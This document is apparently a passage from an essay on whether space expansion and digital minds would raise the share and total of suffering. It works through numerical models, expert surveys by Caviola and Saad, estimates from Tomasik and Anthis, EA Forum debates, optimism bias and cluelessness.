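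The result depends on the third assumption, because relief is always 5% of what altruists spend. DiGiovanni accepts the other figures for the sake of argument but allows a ratio of at most 10 to 1.

| Altruistic spending per unit of anti-altruistic spending | Expected relief | New disvalue | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 1 unit less |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 units more |

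The break-even ratio is therefore 20 to 1, which lies between the two guesses. It depends on the other guesses. If the universe had only a 10% chance of containing anyone to rescue, altruists would need the full 40 to 1 to break even. DiGiovanni still counts rescue missions as a point in favor of human survival, but one too weak to outweigh the suffering humans would add.

This estimate is about totals. If disvalue means suffering, it compares suffering removed with suffering added and ignores happiness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their factor of two an upper bound, because altruists might run out of suffering to relieve. The bound is also generous because it counts only the new suffering that anti-altruists create deliberately, not suffering that is a by-product of ordinary industry and computing.

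Correcting that omission can reverse the favorable result in the earlier spending model. Suppose altruists spend 1% of all resources and outspend anti-altruists 40 to 1. As before, deliberate spending produces 1,000 times as much experience as other spending, and half of the experience from other spending is suffering. Anti-altruists then create 0.25 units of suffering and altruists relieve 0.5 in expectation, which matches the favorable two-to-one result. But ordinary activity adds another 0.49 units, so the civilization creates 0.74 units of suffering and relieves only 0.5.

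Tomasik makes the same kind of objection on a much larger scale. He supposes that every reachable planet has suffering wildlife and that the settlers are committed to helping it. He still expects settlement to raise total suffering, because the settlers' computers could use far more of each star's energy than life on a planet does. If settlers captured a thousandth of a star's light for computing, they would have two million times as much energy as reaches an Earth-like planet. Even if they ended all suffering on that planet, total suffering would rise unless their computers produced less than a two-millionth as much suffering per unit of energy as the planet had.

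The share could still fall a long way. Suppose the planet has one unit of experience, 60% of it suffering. The settlers come on a rescue mission and end all the animals' suffering, but they also run computers with two million units of experience, 1% of it suffering. The share of suffering around that star drops from 60% to 1%, while total suffering rises from 0.6 units to 20,000.

People could also help some animals without settling space. Pearce argues that only humans or their successors could phase out the suffering of wild animals on Earth. That is a reason to prefer human survival to extinction, but not a reason to expand. DiGiovanni suggests that AI systems with little or no sentience might do this even if humans were extinct.

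### Leaving the decision to descendants

If we can't tell whether settlement would be good, we might leave the choice to people who know more. Our descendants could study the question and decide not to expand, or to stop expanding, but only if humanity survives. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that for this to help, our descendants would have to make a better decision than we could. They would need good values and a better understanding of what settlement would be like. They would also have to act on their conclusion even when ignoring it would be very profitable, and coordinate well enough that no group set out on its own. Modest progress on all of this wouldn't be enough, because one determined group could start the expansion that everyone else had rejected.

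The larger problem is that agents good enough to stop would probably have settled space fairly humanely anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from futures in which indifferent or malicious agents are in control, and they wouldn't stop. A footnote illustrates this with a table of made-up values for settlement, in which each column and each row has a 50% chance of being correct.

| What we would value after reflection | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
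|---|---|---|
| Mainly preventing disvalue | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can decide not to settle |
| Creating value as well | −5 | 100 |

Good agents use the option only in the top right cell, where it saves ten units. The 100 units of harm in the cell beside it remain. If the two chances are independent, the option improves the average over all four cells from −3.75 to −1.25, so settlement still isn't worthwhile in expectation. In a separate model, where the 90% confidence interval for the value of the future ran from −0.9 to 0.9, the estimated option value was just 0.07.

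Tomasik is even more skeptical. He thinks that if people discovered a vast new source of computing power, most of them would use it to run many more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. DiGiovanni adds that descendants who changed their minds about expansion after it had begun would find it very hard to stop.

These calculations are about net value, but option value affects total suffering and the suffering share differently. Suppose good and indifferent agents are equally likely to control the future, and either would fill a region with 100 units of experience. Suffering would make up 1% of that experience under good agents and 50% under indifferent ones. Expected suffering is 25.5 units, and the size-weighted share is 25.5%. If the good agents decide not to settle, expected suffering falls slightly, to 25 units. But all the expected experience then comes from indifferent agents,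 so the size-weighted share rises to 50%.

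## Stated probabilities and expert surveys

Very few people have estimated the future share of suffering numerically. Most published figures are for related questions, such as whether total suffering will rise or whether happiness will exceed suffering, so they need some interpretation before they can be applied to the share.

### Tomasik's numbers

Tomasik estimates a roughly 70% chance that colonizing space would cause more suffering than it prevents. He leaves out any bargains that people worried about suffering might strike with supporters of colonization. The remaining 30% covers futures in which colonization reduces suffering overall, for instance by keeping out crueler settlers.

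In an online discussion, Tomasik also accepted a range of 2 to 50 for expected happiness divided by expected suffering, which he thought seemed reasonable if we trade pleasure against pain at the rates most people would accept. Because this is a ratio of two expected amounts, it converts to a size-weighted share of suffering of about 33% to 2%.

He can hold both views because his 70% is the probability that colonization increases total suffering, regardless of how much happiness it creates. Suppose colonization would create 900 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. It would raise total suffering unless it also prevented at least 100 units of suffering elsewhere. Someone who gives that a 30% chance should put the probability of an increase at about 70%, even if colonization would create far more happiness than 900 units.

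We also can't tell from the range of 2 to 50 whether the share of suffering would fall. If suffering makes up 20% of experience today (the figure used in earlier examples), the range runs from a tenfold fall to a rise of two thirds. If it makes up 60%, because small wild animals dominate the sum, every value in the range would be an improvement.

Tomasik called the ordinary exchange rates "insane." As he described them, people would accept a minute of medieval torture for a few days or weeks of good life. At his own rate, he thought the future was almost guaranteed to be negative in expectation. If the ordinary rate is one week of good life for that minute and someone else would demand 20 years, that person counts the torture about a thousand times as heavily. If all future suffering were of this kind, switching to that person's rate would lower the ratio of happiness to suffering from 2–50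 to 0.002–0.05. Suffering's share would rise from 2–33% to 95–99.8%, even though everyone's experiences would be the same.

Tomasik came closer to forecasting the share in a July 2019 comment on West's post. He suggested a chance of perhaps more than 80% that the future will be very alien to our values, and a 50% chance that an alien future will be net negative. Together, these estimates imply at least a 40% chance of a net negative future. If we weigh happiness and suffering equally, that is also the chance that suffering will make up more than half of all experience.

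A similar estimate, from another discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance that human-inspired colonization would create more suffering than happiness slightly below 50%. The estimate starts from 50% because it is unclear whether a random collection of minds would experience more suffering than happiness. Fairly equal societies might do better than that even if everyone were selfish, because everyone could look after themselves. But societies in which a powerful few oppress everyone else have been very common.

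West earlier asked whether any chance of a future shaped by human values should make the expected value positive. Tomasik's figures aren't enough to answer that. Even if alien futures are equally likely to be good or bad, their average value may not be zero, because the bad ones could be more extreme than the good ones. In an invented example where alien futures have a probability of 80% and human-shaped ones 20%, sufficiently bad alien futures could make the overall expected value negative.

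| Average net welfare of alien futures | Average net welfare of human-shaped futures | Expected net welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | +2 |
| −1 | +10 | +1.2 |
| −5 | +10 | −2 |

All three rows are compatible with a 40% chance of a net negative future. Tomasik agreed that the expected value is plausibly positive by the values of many people on the Forum, though he thought many scenarios could be strongly negative.

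### What experts on digital minds expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people, conducted in February and March 2025, on the future of digital minds. Caviola and Saad recruited participants through research groups, academic networks, AI policy organizations and professional contacts, and by writing to people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. The sample included 18 digital-minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise.

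In one question, participants assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They then considered all the digital minds in existence ten years after its creation and completed the sentence "The collective digital mind welfare will (in expectation) be on net" on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The 52 answers leaned slightly positive, with a median of 5 and a mean of 4.4, but about a fifth were below 4.

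The optimists expected designers to build minds that enjoy their work, partly because contented systems might be more productive or easier to sell. They also thought digital minds might be able to edit themselves to avoid bad experiences. The pessimists expected owners to treat digital minds as tools, give them monotonous tasks and optimize them for obedience, with no law to protect them. Some also worried about harsh training, though the median participant expected only 10% of digital minds' welfare to occur before deployment.

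Other answers in the survey suggest that deliberate kindness is less dependable. Participants broadly expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds can be benefited or harmed. Their median estimate was that only 37% of digital minds would be created by people who meant to create digital minds, although opinion was sharply divided. Designers who don't realize that a system can feel have no reason to make it happy for its own sake. This objection doesn't apply to the commercial argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's concern for the system.

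If one unit of happiness offsets one unit of suffering, a positive answer on the seven-point scale is compatible with any share of suffering below one half. The experts' growth forecasts make this vagueness more important. Caviola and Saad asked how long digital minds would take to match the combined welfare capacity of various numbers of humans, where welfare capacity is how much a being can be benefited or harmed.

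| Combined capacity equal to | Median years after the first digital mind | Mean years, leaving out answers of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 | 13 |
| 1 million humans | 2 | 33 |
| 1 billion humans | 5 | 89 |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 | 498 |

A trillion humans' worth of capacity is about 125 times that of everyone alive now. Suppose human experience is 20% suffering, and digital minds have 125 times as much experience, 40% of it suffering. Their net welfare is positive, so a participant who foresaw this could have answered 5. Yet the overall share of suffering would double to about 40%, and total suffering would be about 250 times as high. If only 5% of digital experience were suffering, the share would drop to about 5%, and the total would still rise about 32-fold. (Both calculations leave out animals.)

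Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. That could inflate the growth forecasts, but its effect on the welfare question is harder to guess, because some people enter the field out of fear of digital suffering and others out of hope for a flourishing digital civilization. Fifteen participants also skipped the welfare question. If all of them expected a negative outcome, pessimists would make up about 37% of the sample instead of a fifth.

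The definition of a digital mind also excluded any system with much less welfare capacity than a typical human, so the answers don't cover simulated insects or suffering subroutines. One participant expected simpler minds to become so numerous that, within a year or two, their total welfare capacity would be comparable to humanity's.

To test whether better judges held different views, Caviola and Saad scored participants on how well they predicted their colleagues' answers and compared those scores with about 50 other items. No relationship remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the scores give no good reason to trust either the optimists or the pessimists more. No repeat of the survey seems to have appeared in 2026.

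Even a perfect survey of this kind would be limited evidence about expansion. Participants thought mostly about companies in the United States and China during a single decade. Settling other stars would take far longer, and different agents might be in charge by then.

### Adding up the arguments

Anthis breaks the question into 23 arguments about the expected value of human expansion, rather than asking experts for an overall impression. Six support a positive value, six support a negative one, and eleven could support either. He scores each argument by how much evidence it provides, then combines the scores.

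Several of the arguments Anthis lists concern motives, evolution and threats. Two others concern whether the beings who can suffer will also be able to protect themselves. Their self-interest will keep suffering down if most of them can leave a bad situation, but not if most are small, strange minds without political power. Anthis also lists "treadmills," the tendency of people to remain unhappy despite great wealth. But a treadmill might return people to mild contentment, which would limit happiness without creating misery.

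Some evidence supports arguments on both sides. Anthis notes that factory farming is arguably unintentional, since few people want animals to suffer, which suggests that human intentions are mostly good. But it is also arguably intentional, since people could end it and choose not to. He tries to avoid double counting by dividing such evidence among the arguments it supports, but how he divides it is a matter of judgment.

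When he combined his own scores and other people's by various methods, the total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how often the calculation gave each result, not how likely each future is.

How the scores are combined can matter as much as the scores themselves. Suppose three arguments for a good future score 3 each, and two arguments for a bad one score 5 and 1. Simple addition gives 9 against 6, which favors the good future. If each extra point instead means ten times as much evidence, the totals are 3,000 against 100,010, which favors the bad future.

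Anthis says readers should take all such estimates "with golf balls of salt." He concludes that the expected value of expansion is not highly positive, and that people should work on improving the long-term future before trying to make it larger. His list also includes moral questions, such as whether creating a happy person is as good as making an existing person happier, so his totals combine forecasts with moral judgments.

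### Votes on the Effective Altruism Forum

The EA Forum's *existential choices debate week* in March 2025 involved many more people in the argument. Users voted on whether the next available researcher or donation would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by improving the futures in which we survive. The organizers' round-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image, without figures.

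An average would have been hard to interpret anyway. In *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett 2025), a user called Bella favored reducing extinction risk mainly because she doubted that anyone could do much to improve the future. Michael St. Jules favored improving the future because he doesn't think that ensuring future beings exist is valuable for their own sake. Neither vote required a view about how much suffering there will be. The statement's definition of survival also included a world run by intelligent machines, but William Kiely said he had ignored this definition when he voted.

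Some comments contained forecasts. John Salter thought the far future "seems net negative on average" on our current trajectory. Zach Groff thought it positive, but not robustly so. He argued on theoretical grounds that spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading, and he found the historical record ambiguous. Charlie Harrison warned that the expected value could be very bad if people treat digital minds as they now treat livestock.

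A year later, the EA Forum held a debate on whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly everything people can) will go well for animals if it goes well for humans. The question matters for the share of suffering because animals vastly outnumber humans. In *AGI & Animals* (2026), Steven Rouk described the final vote as a slight majority for "disagree," with much uncertainty and few people mostly agreeing. These votes are also ambiguous. Buhler placed himself at 0% agreement to indicate that nobody should assume the effect on animals would be good, but he was agnostic about whether it would be bad.

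### Are people biased toward optimism?

People's optimism is evidence for a good future only to the extent that they would be less optimistic if a bad one were coming. Suppose 80% of people would be optimistic if the future were going to be good, and 60% if it were going to be bad. Someone who is 50% confident in a good future should then become only 57% confident after meeting one optimist.

One writer on the Forum proposed an evolutionary reason for such a bias. People who were hopeful about humanity's future may have had more children or a stronger will to survive, so hopefulness could have spread whether or not it was accurate. The writer compared optimism with pessimism and agnosticism, two rival views among people who care about the distant future. Such pessimism recommends a smaller population, so people who held it would probably have left fewer descendants.

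A critic replied that nobody has shown that beliefs about the distant future are heritable or that they affected our ancestors' reproduction. One could just as easily invent a story in which evolution favored pessimists, who notice dangers, or agnostics, who don't waste effort on remote questions. The critic also pointed out that many people feel neutral about creating additional happy lives, which would be surprising if evolution had strongly favored wanting a larger future.

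The critic is right that the specific claim lacks evidence. People never had to form opinions about galaxies full of digital minds while they were evolving. A general tendency toward hope could still influence those opinions, but no one in the exchange estimates how strongly.

Social pressure is easier to observe. Tomasik, who would rather bargain with supporters of colonization than fight them, worries about suffering reducers becoming "a despised group." When Salter gave his bleak forecast, another user asked why he didn't work to increase the risk of extinction. He answered that it would be hard without breaking good rules such as not lying or killing. People who expect that question may keep similar forecasts to themselves. Anthis says that most of the people he spoke to who prioritize the long-term future had never explicitly considered whether expansion would be good, so their optimism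 may have been an untested assumption.

Specialists may misjudge what their colleagues think. Caviola and Saad found that AI research and policy experts predicted, on average, that their group's median probability of digital minds by 2040 would be 32%, when it was actually 50%. Pressure not to voice unusual views could explain the gap, but so could a self-selected sample. If something similar happens with forecasts of suffering, anonymous surveys will be more informative than public debates.

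Bias can also make forecasts too pessimistic. Anthis mentions that people may overemphasize suffering when they judge how well lives go. One participant in the 2025 debate, who suspected that reducing extinction risk does harm, admitted to being biased because work on reducing suffering had first drawn them to effective altruism. Biases on both sides are a reason to be less confident in either forecast, but we can't infer from them how far to revise our estimates or in which direction.

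### Cluelessness

A more radical objection is that nobody can forecast the balance of good and bad so far ahead. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, distinguishes two versions. In the strong version, we are entirely ignorant of how good or bad the world will be thousands to billions of years from now, and our evidence favors neither side. In the weak version, we are ignorant enough that our decisions should take our ignorance into account. He considers the strong version plausible and the weak one probable.

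One of his arguments comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper argued that we can't predict the course of history because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, and if we could predict what people will come to know, we would know it already. This argument seems too strong if it is meant to rule out every long-range forecast. For example, we can predict that no civilization will use more energy than it can collect, even without knowing what will be discovered in the next million years.

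Kruus also cites the poor record of forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of political and economic experts declined toward chance about five years out. Some demographers think nobody should forecast populations more than about 30 years ahead. Estimates of the future's value, by contrast, often assume that lives will go well on average for 100 million to 10 billion years.

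This is strong evidence against extending historical trends, such as falling violence or growing fish farms, across cosmic time, but weaker evidence against arguments that don't rely on trends, such as the claim that agents rarely want suffering for its own sake. That claim could hold for as long as there are agents with goals. But Kruus warns that general principles of human behavior could also stop applying, and nobody has tested any of them over such long periods.

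Ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability. Someone might treat every share of suffering from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which gives a 1% chance that suffering will be below 1% of experience. Someone else with the same evidence might consider the ratio of happiness to suffering instead, and treat every tenfold range from a millionth to a million as equally likely. That gives about a 33% chance of a share below 1%, though both people expect an average share of 50%.

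During the 2025 debate, David Mathers wrote "I genuinely have no idea," and DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer from an impartial altruistic perspective. Having no idea differs from being 50% confident. If someone's probability is exactly 50%, a slightly better argument for one side should make them lean that way. But if their probability is a range from 20% to 80%, the same argument might shift it to 22% to 82%, and they would still have no lean.

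A compromise is to state a number along with its *resilience*, or how little it would change with further evidence or thought. One person who had published estimates on such questions later called many of them highly unstable, no longer stood by answers of 1% and 99%, and planned to add measures of resilience. Such a measure would make Tomasik's 70% and Anthis's scores more useful, since readers could then tell a considered judgment from a first guess.

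Someone who is very unsure what the share of suffering will be can also be fairly confident that the total will rise. Someone might, for example, consider every power of ten equally likely for the ratio of happiness to suffering, from one-to-a-billion up to a billion-to-one. If the share starts at 20% and civilization expands a million-fold, total suffering falls only if there are more than about five million units of happiness for each unit of suffering. This person gives that a probability of about 13%, so they should be about 87% confident that total suffering would rise. This assumes that nobody else would have settled the same space and that the settlers wouldn't find anyone there to rescue.
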